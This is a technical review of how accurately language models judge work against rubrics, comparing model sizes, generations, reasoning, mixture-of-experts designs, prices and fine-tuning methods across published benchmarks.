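Larger models usually apply criteria more accurately than smaller ones from the same family. The difference is large among older or very small models and much smaller among recent ones. A newer model can also be more accurate than an older one several times its size, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Early evidence

Before using a model to pick the less harmful of two replies, Bai and colleagues tested in 2022 whether models could do this. They turned 438 pairs of replies into multiple-choice questions about which reply was more helpful, honest and harmless. They compared language models of up to 52 billion parameters with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human choices. Accuracy rose with size, and the larger models did significantly better still when they wrote out their reasoning first. The trend suggested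 that models above 52 billion parameters would match the preference models.

Models already got well over 90% right on an older set of 221 pairs, which left little room for a larger model to do better. The researchers therefore wrote 217 harder pairs to see the effect of size. Some of these set an evasive reply against one that was both harmless and helpful. Recent comparisons have the same problem, because an easy test can make a small model look as good as a large one.

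### Comparisons within a family

The fairest comparison is between models from the same developer and generation, because they differ less in ways other than size. Pan and colleagues tested three families on the easy set of RubricEval, and Peng and colleagues tested two on the research reports and coding records of RuVerBench.

| Family | Test | Balanced accuracy by size | Total gain | Error removed per doubling |
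|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | RubricEval, easy | 8B: 63.8; 70B: 82.9 | 19.1 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 | RubricEval, easy | 7B: 65.2; 32B: 76.6 | 11.4 | 17% |
| Qwen3 | RubricEval, easy | 8B: 81.7; 235B: 89.9 | 8.1 | 11% |
| GPT-OSS | Research reports | 20B: 85.6; 120B: 88.9 | 3.3 | 10% |
| GPT-OSS | Coding records | 20B: 72.3; 120B: 77.1 | 4.8 | 7% |
| Qwen3.5 | Research reports | 9B: 88.1; 27B: 89.8; 122B: 89.3 | 1.2 | 3% |
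| Qwen3.5 | Coding records | 9B: 71.6; 27B: 74.0; 122B: 75.0 | 3.4 | 3% |

The last column is calculated from the smallest and largest model in each row, and "error" means 100 minus balanced accuracy. Llama's error fell from 36.2 to 17.1 as its size grew 8.75 times, or about 3.1 doublings, so each doubling removed an average of about 21% of the remaining error. This is a fairer measure than points gained, because a judge that starts at 88% can gain at most 12 points.

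The largest model beats the smallest in every row, but later training may explain part of the Llama and Qwen3 gains. The smaller Llama is version 3.1 and the larger is version 3.3. The Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters is from the original release, while the one with 235 billion is a July 2025 update.

The Qwen3.5 gains are also small enough to be partly or wholly due to chance. On the 1,615 report criteria, two equally good judges could easily differ by a point or two. The coding score is even noisier because it depends on so few unmet criteria.

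The category scores suggest that model size affects accuracy on coding records more than the overall scores imply. The two largest categories, task and rules, have the most reliable scores. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3.5 model, accuracy rose by 6.5 points on task criteria and 7.1 on rules. For GPT-OSS, it rose by 4.9 and 5.8. The two small categories, tool use and planning, count for half of the overall score but show no pattern. On tool use, accuracy rose by 14.4 points with size for GPT-OSS but fell by 0.2 for Qwen3.5. On planning, it fell by 5.7 points for GPT-OSS and rose by 0.4 for Qwen3.5.

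### A series from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

Two or three model sizes are too few to show the shape of a trend. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about training a model to write rubrics, tests a longer series, with six Qwen3 models as judges. An 8-billion-parameter model writes a short weighted rubric for each question, a separate judge scores the candidate answers against it, and the researchers check whether the better answer got the highest score.

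The table gives results on two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, and on two of RewardBench 2's six categories.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1 | 34.0 | 27.6 | 25.9 |
| 1.7B | 46.0 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| 4B | 61.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 57.9 |
| 8B | 59.5 | 58.0 | 52.1 | 55.5 |
| 14B | 67.6 | 62.3 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 32B | 66.5 | 61.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 |

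Some of these scores are below chance. Most RewardBench 2 items have one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing gives about 25%. The smallest judge scored 22.1% because it got only 1.4% on a category of items with several correct answers. It averaged 26.3% on the other five categories, so it was probably guessing.

On JudgeBench, the two smallest judges scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because they gave some pairs of answers tied scores. A tie doesn't count as identifying the better answer, so a judge that ties on a third of the pairs and guesses on the rest will be right only a third of the time. These figures are therefore not comparable with those for judges that must choose an answer.

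Accuracy rose steeply up to 4 billion parameters, more slowly up to 14 billion, and not at all after that. The comparison between the 14-billion and 32-billion judges is very uncertain, though, because their scores differ by only three of the 350 pairs in this version of JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues retrained the rubric writer with each judge, so the rubrics changed along with judge size. The change in rubrics affected accuracy about as much as some of the differences in size did. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 59.5% on RewardBench 2 and 58.0% on JudgeBench with rubrics from its own writer, but 62.4% and 62.3% with rubrics from the writer trained alongside the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge also scored 62.3% on JudgeBench, so its apparent gain over the 8-billion-parameter judge may come from the rubrics.

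Even when both judges used rubrics from the same writer, the judge with 8 billion parameters was much more accurate than the one with 1.7 billion. Accuracy was 62.4% versus 46.0% on RewardBench 2 and 62.3% versus 43.4% on JudgeBench.

Better rubrics made up for much of the difference in model size. On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 39.7% with rubrics from an untrained model, which was lower than the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's score with rubrics from the trained writer. In the same comparison on JudgeBench, the larger judge scored slightly higher, at 46.6% against 43.4%.

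One example shows why the trained rubrics help a small judge. The task is to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Under the untrained writer's rubric, the judge has to check whether the answer applies the formulas correctly and finds the maximum by a valid method. The trained writer's rubric puts 80% of the weight on one criterion, which gives the correct area as 144, so the judge only has to look for that number. But if the number in the rubric were wrong, even a larger judge would grade by it unless it ignored the rubric.

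### Is there a size beyond which accuracy stops rising?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, compared models' verdicts with people's on 940 criteria. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 30 billion, and it stayed between 0.74 and 0.80 for models with 120 and 235 billion. They conclude that a judge needs a certain level of capability, beyond which increases in size make little difference.

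Very small models seem to need more capability before they can judge at all, since the 0.6-billion-parameter model's scores were near random. The evidence for a fixed threshold around 30 billion parameters is much weaker. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues name Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B as graders. If these are also the 7-billion and 30-billion models in the agreement test, the jump in kappa may reflect the newer model generation as well as the larger size.

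The results above 30 billion parameters may not be flat either. A rise in kappa from 0.74 to 0.80 would remove almost a quarter of the disagreement that remains after allowing for chance. With 940 criteria, that rise could be a real improvement or mostly noise.

Any threshold would also depend on what the judge has to check. In the series from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on safety stopped rising at 4 billion, but accuracy on factual questions was still rising slightly at 32 billion. This may be because larger models store more facts, though the rubric writer's knowledge could affect both results.

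Errors in the reference labels could also make accuracy seem to level off. Suppose a share *e* of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random and a judge is truly right a share *a* of the time. Its measured accuracy is then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a random 10% of labels are wrong, a true improvement in accuracy from 80% to 90% appears as an improvement from 74% to 82%. Random errors shrink every gain by the same proportion, but measured accuracy still rises when true accuracy does. Even a perfect judge would score only 90%.

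That limit doesn't explain why the larger Qwen3.5 models did no better than about 90% on research reports, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% against the same labels. On the two benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored 86.4% and 79.1% without a rubric, far above their best rubric judge. The labels therefore left plenty of room for larger judges to improve, and the plateau must come from the judges, the rubrics or both.

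On RubricEval's hard set, Gemini 3 Pro's score is already close to the limit set by label errors, so a better judge might not score much higher.

The remaining possibility is that accuracy keeps rising with model size but easy tests hide it. Results on coding records give this some support. Between its smallest and largest models, Qwen3.5 gained 3.4 points on coding records and 1.2 on reports, while GPT-OSS gained 4.8 and 3.3. But coding records are long and leave more room for improvement, and the gains on them were no larger as a share of the remaining error.

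Models can differ on hard criteria for reasons other than size. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B scored almost the same on RubricEval's easy set (89.6% and 89.9%), but on the hard set the smaller GPT-OSS scored 75.9% and Qwen3 scored 63.9%. Pan and colleagues did not test a small and a large open model from the same family on the hard set, so their results don't show how much size helps there.

A slow rise in accuracy with model size, with diminishing returns, fits the evidence better than a sharp threshold. Most gains among recent models are too small to distinguish from noise, but an improvement of a few points could matter a great deal to someone who uses a model to make millions of verdicts.

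### Newer models and reasoning

Using a newer generation of model can improve accuracy more than a large increase in size. On RubricEval's easy set, Qwen2.5-7B had a balanced accuracy of 65.2% and Qwen2.5-32B had 76.6%. Qwen3-8B, a newer model almost the same size as Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.7%.

The contrast is even greater on research reports. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, scored 51.6%, little better than guessing, while Qwen3.5-9B, a model of about the same size from 2026, scored 88.1%. A Qwen3.5 model more than 13 times larger scored only 1.2 points higher than that.

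These comparisons don't show which part of the newer training helped, because newer models have often learned from more and better data, and many have also learned to reason before they answer. Pan and colleagues tested one pair that isolates reasoning better. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 80.4% on the easy set, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary version. Both models wrote a rationale before the verdict, so the 3.8-point gain comes on top of any benefit from the rationale.

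Most of that gain came from instructions in which the user sets explicit constraints on the answer. QwQ-32B was 9.5 points better on these, but only about 1 point better on conversations with several turns and on criteria from system instructions.

Jayarao and colleagues tested three small Qwen3 models as judges, varying size and reasoning separately. Each model chose the better of two answers and was shown every pair in both orders. The averages below cover four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety, and reasoning problems.

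| Judge | Average, no reasoning | Average, with reasoning | Safety, no reasoning | Safety, with reasoning | Safety, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.9 | 62.0 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 44.0 |
| 1.7B | 67.6 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.5 |
| 4B | 79.1 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points at every model size. It brought the 1.7-billion-parameter model to within 1.2 points of the 4-billion-parameter model without reasoning. With reasoning, the smaller model used about 1.8 times as much computation on average as it did without. If computation per token is proportional to model size, that is still somewhat less than the larger model uses without reasoning.

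On safety questions, reasoning barely changed the accuracy of the two smaller models, while moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters without reasoning added nearly 13 points. A written rubric raised the 1.7-billion model's accuracy by the same amount, from 71.6% to 84.5%. The rubric did not help the 0.6-billion model, which suggests that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to use one.

These models are all very small by current standards. It is unclear whether reasoning and size trade off in the same way among frontier models, especially when the judge has to find evidence in a long record.

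### Total and active parameters

Models are harder to compare by size when some don't use all their parameters at once. In a *dense* model, every parameter helps process every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, but the computation for each token depends mostly on the number of active parameters, meaning those used for that token.

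The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more parameters than the dense Qwen3.5-27B, but it uses only about a ninth as many for each token. Peng and colleagues tested both, along with another model of each type from the same family.

| Qwen3.5 model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Reports | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 89.8 | 74.0 |
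| 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 89.3 | 70.8 |
| 122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 89.3 | 75.0 |

Neither total nor active parameter count predicts the ranking on both tasks. The 35-billion-parameter model did worst on coding records, as expected from its low active count, but on reports it beat the 9-billion model, which uses three times as many parameters per token. The 122-billion model came first on coding, although the 27-billion model has more active parameters. Four models with such close scores are too few to show which count matters more.

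The distinction between total and active parameters makes the RubricHub result harder to interpret. If its 30-billion-parameter model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, that model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than half as many as the 7-billion-parameter model it beat. The rise in agreement would then come either from the larger total size, despite the smaller active size, or from the newer model generation.

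A mixture-of-experts judge can be fast for its total size because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, but a developer running it on their own hardware still needs enough memory to hold all of them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B looks like a good choice for judging research reports where memory is plentiful, but its overall score on coding records was the lowest of the four.

### More expensive models

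A model's price is an even less reliable guide to its judging accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch reran their nine-dataset test with a higher-priced model from each of three vendors. Each model judged one criterion per call, with reasoning at its vendor's default setting.

| Cheaper judge | More expensive judge | Cost at list prices | Overall accuracy | Change without learners' essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
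| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 times | 50.1 → 52.2 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0 times | 57.3 → 55.4 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.5 times | 51.0 → 54.3 | +1.5 |

Comparing three pairs of models on nine datasets gave 27 differences in accuracy. The change from the cheaper model to the more expensive one ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 7.5, with a median gain of 0.5. The more expensive model did better in 14 cases, did worse in 11, and tied exactly in two.

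Only two of the 27 differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both were gains for the more expensive models on essays by English learners, of 5.7 points for Terra and 7.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even so, the two models matched the human level on only about 20% and 23% of the criteria for these essays, compared with 51.4% for single human raters.

In both comparisons, the cheaper model had the benefit of newer training, so the results don't show that larger models are no better at judging. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, almost seven months before Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available, and the tested version of DeepSeek V4 Pro was older than V4.1 Flash.

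Luna and Terra came out on the same day, so their comparison avoids that problem. But Terra produced fewer than half as many reasoning tokens as Luna, so if Terra is the larger model, reasoning less may have offset some of the benefit of its size. The three expensive models were not necessarily their vendors' best, and OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not tested.

Peng and colleagues' results suggest that higher-tier models have a small advantage. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat V4 Flash by 0.6 points on research reports and 2.5 on coding records. Claude Opus 4.7 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2.3 and 2.0 points respectively, but Opus was also the newer version. A developer who can afford only one model has good reason to test the cheaper one first.

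### What a scaling law would require

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts performance from size, data or computation. For judges of different sizes, a simple version might be:

error = c + k × N^(−b)

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is the error that remains however large the model becomes. *k* sets the scale of the error above *c*, and *b* controls how quickly that error falls as *N* grows. With *b* = 0.2, for example, each doubling in size would remove about 13% of the error above *c*.

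Pan et al., Peng et al., EvoLM and RubricHub report scores at separate sizes, but none fits a formula like this to those scores. Their results would not support one formula for all families, because in the within-family comparisons above, doubling the size removed anywhere from 3% to 21% of the error. Most families have only two or three tested sizes, and a formula with three unknown numbers can fit three points almost perfectly even if it predicts the next one badly.

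A controlled experiment would use at least five or six dense models from one family, trained on the same data with the same methods. Researchers would run each model once without reasoning and once with a fixed limit on reasoning tokens. Otherwise, a larger model that reasons less could look no better than a smaller one, as may have happened with Terra.

A comparison of model sizes would need to give every judge the same prompts and the same rubrics, written or checked by people. On a small sample of coding records, stricter instructions raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points, more than three times the difference between the 9-billion-parameter and 122-billion-parameter models. Researchers should therefore test several prompts at every size, since the best prompt for a small judge may work less well for a larger one.

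The criteria should range from easy to hard, and no tested model should help select or label them. To separate difficulty from length, the researchers could place the same evidence in short and long versions of a record. They would also need several people to label each item to estimate how much label errors lower the scores.

If two judges are each right about 90% of the time and make their errors independently, a test would need about 900 met and 900 unmet criteria to distinguish a 2-point difference in balanced accuracy from chance. It would need fewer if the judges shared many errors. The coding half of RuVerBench has enough work to make long-record judging realistic, but its 145 unmet criteria are too few to detect a 2-point effect of model size.

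## Whether training a model to judge helps

Fine-tuning a model to judge usually makes it much better at grading work that resembles its training data. The advantage shrinks on unfamiliar work and sometimes disappears. A small fine-tuned judge can also match a larger general-purpose model on some kinds of work, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### Four ways to train a judge

Each training example contains a task, one or more answers and a verdict, and often a criterion and an explanation. The verdict may come from people, from a stronger model or from a known correct answer.

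The simplest method is imitation, or *supervised fine-tuning*. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used it to train models to judge maths answers. For each question, they gave GPT-4o one right and one wrong answer and had it write several judgments, each with an explanation and a verdict. They discarded the judgments that chose the wrong answer, then trained a smaller model to reproduce the remaining ones token by token.

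The discarded judgments are useful in another method, *direct preference optimization*. The model sees a judgment with a correct verdict next to one with a wrong verdict, and training widens the gap between their probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β × (C − W))

*C* is how much the log-probability of the correct judgment has risen since training began, and *W* is the same for the wrong judgment. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, often 0.1, scales *C* and *W*. At the start *C* and *W* are both zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and it falls as *C* rises above *W*. But the loss can also fall when both judgments become less likely, if the log-probability of the wrong one drops further. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, add a small imitation term, which works against the drop in the correct judgment's probability.

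With *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own judgments, and a program rewards those whose verdict matches the label. This method needs no explanations from a stronger model. But the program checks only the verdict, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning earns the same reward as a sound judgment.

A judge can also learn to predict a label without writing any text. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, built a judge of this kind from Qwen3-8B. The model converts the work and the criterion into one list of numbers, and each level description into another. A program then measures how similar the work's list is to each level's, with 1 as the maximum, and turns the similarities into probabilities:

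probability of a level = e^(100 × its similarity) ÷ the sum of e^(100 × similarity) over all levels

If the similarities to three levels are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.47, the middle level gets a probability of about 88% and the others get 12% and less than 1%. Training raises the probability of the correct level and adds a penalty that grows with distance from that level. For a confident verdict, the penalty is three times as large when it is three levels off as when it is one level off. Training took 2.8 hours on one processor.

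### Prometheus and the classifier objection

Prometheus (2023) and Prometheus 2 (2024) were early open judges trained to apply rubrics that the user supplies. The first Prometheus learned from tasks, answers and scores that GPT-4 generated for thousands of criteria. These judges appealed to developers, who could run them on their own computers instead of sending private text to a vendor whose model might change.

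On its own test, the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus reached a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for a late-2023 version of the much larger GPT-4. The reference scores also came from GPT-4, so the result shows that Prometheus had learned to reproduce one set of GPT-4's scores, not that it judges better than GPT-4.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested Prometheus and three other fine-tuned judges, all with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on tasks outside their training. Of the other three, JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, and Auto-J was trained both to compare answers and to score them one at a time.

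| Test | Fine-tuned judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between answers in longer conversations | 48.7 to 55.2 | 66.9 |
| Choosing between ordinary answers | 53.0 to 70.0 | 93.5 |
| Choosing when the wrong answer looks better | 16.5 to 46.8 | 64.2 to 76.6 |
| Spotting false answers to questions | 47.9 to 58.3 | 72.5 |
| Spotting toxic chat | 77.1 to 87.4 | 94.5 |

The figures are accuracy in percent. Every fine-tuned judge did worse than guessing on pairs where the wrong answer was more fluent or longer, so the judges had apparently learned to favor fluency or length over correctness.

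Prometheus also depended on the format it was trained on, scoring one answer at a time. On JudgeLM's test, it was right 24.6% of the time when it chose between two answers directly. Accuracy rose to 54.2% when it scored each answer separately and a program compared the scores, but this was still far below GPT-4's 84.2%.

To explain these failures, Huang and colleagues trained three new judges on each of the original datasets. The first used a 7-billion-parameter model and wrote its verdict as text. The second used the same model but output only a label or score. The third was DeBERTa, a classifier about 20 times smaller. The three performed almost equally well on JudgeLM's test, with accuracies of 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, and on Prometheus's test, with correlations of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.84.

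The three judges also gave nearly the same scores as each other, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on Prometheus's test. Judges this accurate would have correlated at only about 0.7 if their errors had been independent. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier that has learned the patterns in one dataset and can no longer follow new instructions.

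The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion well. If a small classifier can match a judge on the training task, the judge's high score there is no evidence that it can apply criteria in general.

The evidence that the judges could no longer follow instructions is weaker. For factual errors and toxicity, rewriting the prompt to name the quality being judged made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy, which is consistent with the objection. But a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy on safety comparisons from 71.8% to 86.9%. The judges also did badly when the prompt included worked examples, and JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test fell from 68.2% to 41.1%. However, GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so the examples may simply have been unhelpful.

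Huang and colleagues still found a use for these judges. They let JudgeLM decide the half of the cases on which it was most confident and sent the rest to GPT-4. Average accuracy over four tests was 77.5%, compared with 69.7% for JudgeLM alone and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. Sending a random half to GPT-4 would have given about 74.3%, so JudgeLM's confidence helped identify the cases it was more likely to get wrong.

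### Compared with the same model before training

Each of these early judges had learned from one kind of prompt, so an obvious remedy is to vary the prompts. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the judging instructions, changing the language, the judge's role, the criteria and the format of the verdict. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers in both orders. They trained their model to imitate GPT-4o's judgments on the pairs where GPT-4o chose the right answer both times. For the other pairs, the partly trained model wrote several judgments of its own, and they matched right ones with wrong ones to make preference pairs. About a fifth of the data was ordinary chat, to keep the model from forgetting how to do other tasks.

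The researchers started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which has had no training to follow instructions. They compared their trained model with Qwen's own general-purpose version on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Model | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| General-purpose version | 87.0 |
| Base version, then imitation | 87.7 |
| General-purpose version, then preference pairs | 91.8 |
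| Base version, then imitation and preference pairs | 92.7 |

Training the judge to imitate GPT-4o made it about as good as the general-purpose version, and almost all the improvement over that version came from the preference pairs. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 87.5% to 98.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 96.6%. The training data included many maths solutions, so part of the gain on reasoning may come from the judge having seen similar problems in training.

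This judge kept its other abilities, averaging 83.4 over seven general benchmarks, compared with 83.1 for the general-purpose version. This result answers the strongest form of the classifier objection, at least for a 32-billion-parameter model with varied training data.

Singh and colleagues found larger gains on a harder task. Their judges had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to an olympiad-style maths problem. They saw each pair in both orders and scored only if they chose correctly both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, and always picking the first answer would score zero. The table gives results on problems not in the training data.

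| Model | Before training | Imitation | Preference pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 42.2 | 40.9 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 43.9 | 59.2 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 38.0 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 71.1 |

All three models started not far above guessing and gained more than 30 points from the combined method. Some of this gain may come from learning to ignore the order of the answers, since the scoring heavily penalizes judgments that depend on it. The 8-billion-parameter judges finished more than 20 points ahead of the untrained 24-billion-parameter model, so training mattered far more than size on this task.

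In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used written rubrics in training. They had a model read a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request and write criteria that explained the preference. They kept a rubric only if the same model chose the preferred answer when using it. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write rubrics and one to compare answers with them.

The tuned pair averaged 70.1% across ten tests, while the untuned Qwen3-8B, which also wrote a rubric before judging, averaged 57.7%. More than half of that 12.4-point gain came from two tests, both parts of RewardBench 2. On one of them the untuned model scored 8.1%, worse than guessing, which suggests it had some problem besides telling good answers from bad. The average gain on the other eight was 7.4 points.

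It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from tuning the judge. Liu and colleagues compared a tuned rubric writer and judge with an untuned pair, and EvoLM showed that better rubrics alone can raise a judge's accuracy a lot. Running the untuned judge with the tuned writer's rubrics would separate the two effects.

Liu and colleagues also tested judges that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. Those with 7 billion parameters averaged between 53.8% and 61.7%, and two with 14 billion reached 69.9% and 71.7%. These figures don't show how much reinforcement learning added, because they don't include scores for the same models before training.

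These three studies measured choices between two answers. Yu and colleagues list judging a single answer among their model's weaknesses. RubriX gives more direct evidence because its task is to assign one piece of work a level on a rubric. On 6,749 items whose criteria never appeared in its training, it chose the correct level 75.4% of the time, compared with 49.8% for Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from.

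That comparison favours RubriX in two ways. The untrained model ran with reasoning switched off, and reasoning added about 10 points for small Qwen3 judges in Jayarao and colleagues' experiment. The test items also came from the same sources as the training data. About three quarters came from the dataset made for Prometheus, so the test mostly measures how well a judge reproduces GPT-4's scoring on new rubrics similar to those in the training data.

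A better prompt can also improve a judge without any training, as an example from law shows. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review an answer about a contract, and then prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work the same way. The judge splits the answer into separate claims, marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important claims that are missing. A program turns the marks into scores:

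precision = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant)

recall = correct ÷ (correct + missing)

relevance = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One answer about payment terms contained two correct claims and one irrelevant one, and it didn't mention that the supplier could suspend services if the customer didn't pay. Precision and recall were both 2 ÷ 3, so the relevance score was 0.67.

These scores had a correlation of 0.37 with lawyers' ratings on a company's own contracts and 0.35 on a public dataset. Two ready-made prompts for the same model had correlations between −0.13 and 0.08. The new method still agreed only loosely with the lawyers, and on the public dataset it matched their exact rating less often than the ready-made prompts did (35% against 41% and 45%). Those prompts gave nearly every answer a near-perfect score, which is often right when most answers are good. Even so, a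 developer should try a careful prompt before paying for training, and should use that prompt for the untrained model when comparing it with a trained one.

### Compared with larger general-purpose models

Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter judge that scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4o. Their 7-billion-parameter version scored 88.2%. The larger judge's lead over GPT-4o is probably somewhat inflated, because its score came from a detailed Chinese prompt much like those in its training, while GPT-4o's came from the benchmark's public leaderboard. But the larger judge's scores varied little between three prompts, so the choice of prompt is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

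The tuned 8-billion-parameter pair in *OpenRubrics* averaged 70.1%, slightly below the 71.3% achieved with GPT-4.1 mini writing the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judging. Taking the majority of five votes raised the tuned pair's average to 73.0%. Both commercial models were their vendors' cheap versions and are now old.

The best recent evidence comes from decision models, which return only probabilities. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of them, TypeSafe's commercial model Jev and Perplexity's Decider. They compared each with the three fast general-purpose judges on nine datasets, for 27 comparisons per model, and then with the three more expensive judges on the same datasets.

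| Decision model | Compared with | Significantly ahead | Significantly behind | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Fast judges | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| Jev | More expensive judges | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| Decider | Fast judges | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Decider | More expensive judges | 7 | 6 | 14 |

In 19 comparisons, Jev's accuracy did not differ significantly from a fast judge's. Only 8 of these were precise enough to place the two within 5 points of each other. The other 11 were inconclusive, so they don't show that the judges were equally accurate.

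The difference in cost is much clearer. Judging all nine datasets, about 5,000 criteria, cost 6.3 cents with Jev and 5.8 cents with the Decider. The three fast judges cost between 16 times as much as the decision models (GPT-5.6 Luna with the whole rubric in one call) and 357 times as much (Gemini 3.8 Flash with one criterion per call). Perplexity listed two prices for the Decider. The higher one would double its cost, but the cheapest general-purpose judge would still cost almost nine times as much.

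Decision models are also faster. Jev finished in 29 seconds and the Decider in about two and a half minutes, most of it spent waiting because of Perplexity's request limit. The general-purpose judges took 14 to 105 minutes when given one criterion per call.

The totals hide large differences between datasets. The table shows six of the nine, with accuracy in percent.

| Work judged | Jev | Decider | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
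|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers, yes or no | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| Medical replies, yes or no | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| English learners' essays | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| Single chatbot turns | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| Whole dialogues | 48.6 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 |

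Both decision models did well on yes-or-no criteria. Jev led the fast judges in four comparisons, three of them on the chemistry and medical datasets, and trailed them in four, all on criteria with several levels.

The Decider led mostly on the learners' essays and HelpSteer2, where it beat all three fast judges by 8 to 33 points. On the essays, it reached 51.0% when the question asked for an average level instead of a single choice, almost matching the 51.4% for single human raters. None of the training sources that Perplexity names contains these essays, and Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for the result.

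HelpSteer2 is a much less convincing success, because the Decider's training data included HelpSteer2 labels for all four tested qualities. Perplexity's list of sources doesn't show whether the tested replies were in that data. Even if they weren't, the Decider could have learned which levels these raters usually give. Giving every reply the same level scores 60.0% on this dataset, and the Decider's 63.1% is not significantly better. Without HelpSteer2, the Decider was ahead of the fast judges in 5 comparisons and behind in 5.

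Neither decision model's results show what the training added. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed how it trained Jev, and Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Perplexity turned into the Decider. That Qwen model might already have been good at grading essays.

A developer who wants to use a decision model's probabilities should also check them against labels. On the medical replies, the Decider gave a group of criteria an average 95% probability of being met, but physicians had marked only 78% of them as met. The wording of the question also affected the Decider's accuracy. Adding definitions of "met" and "unmet" to a plain yes-or-no question raised accuracy by 3.4 points on chemistry answers but lowered it by 7.6 points on medical replies.

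Decision models output verdicts without explanations, and they often make the same mistakes as general-purpose judges. But they are now a serious alternative for judging short texts against a large volume of yes-or-no criteria.

### Work unlike the training data

The work a judge grades after training can differ from the training data in its questions, answers or rubrics. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of new questions by having their judges grade new answers to two sets of problems, one from the training data and one not. Mistral-24B, trained with both methods, scored 81.3% on the familiar problems and 71.1% on the new ones. Before training it had scored about 38% on each set, so the new problems were no harder. About three quarters of the gain carried over to new problems, and the rest may come from learning the solutions to the training problems.

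The models under evaluation keep improving, so a judge may have to score answers from stronger models than those it was trained on. Singh and colleagues trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. When both groups were trained with the combined method, the judges trained on older models' answers scored 4 to 8 points lower than the others on the newer answers. They still scored 24 to 28 points higher than the same models before training.

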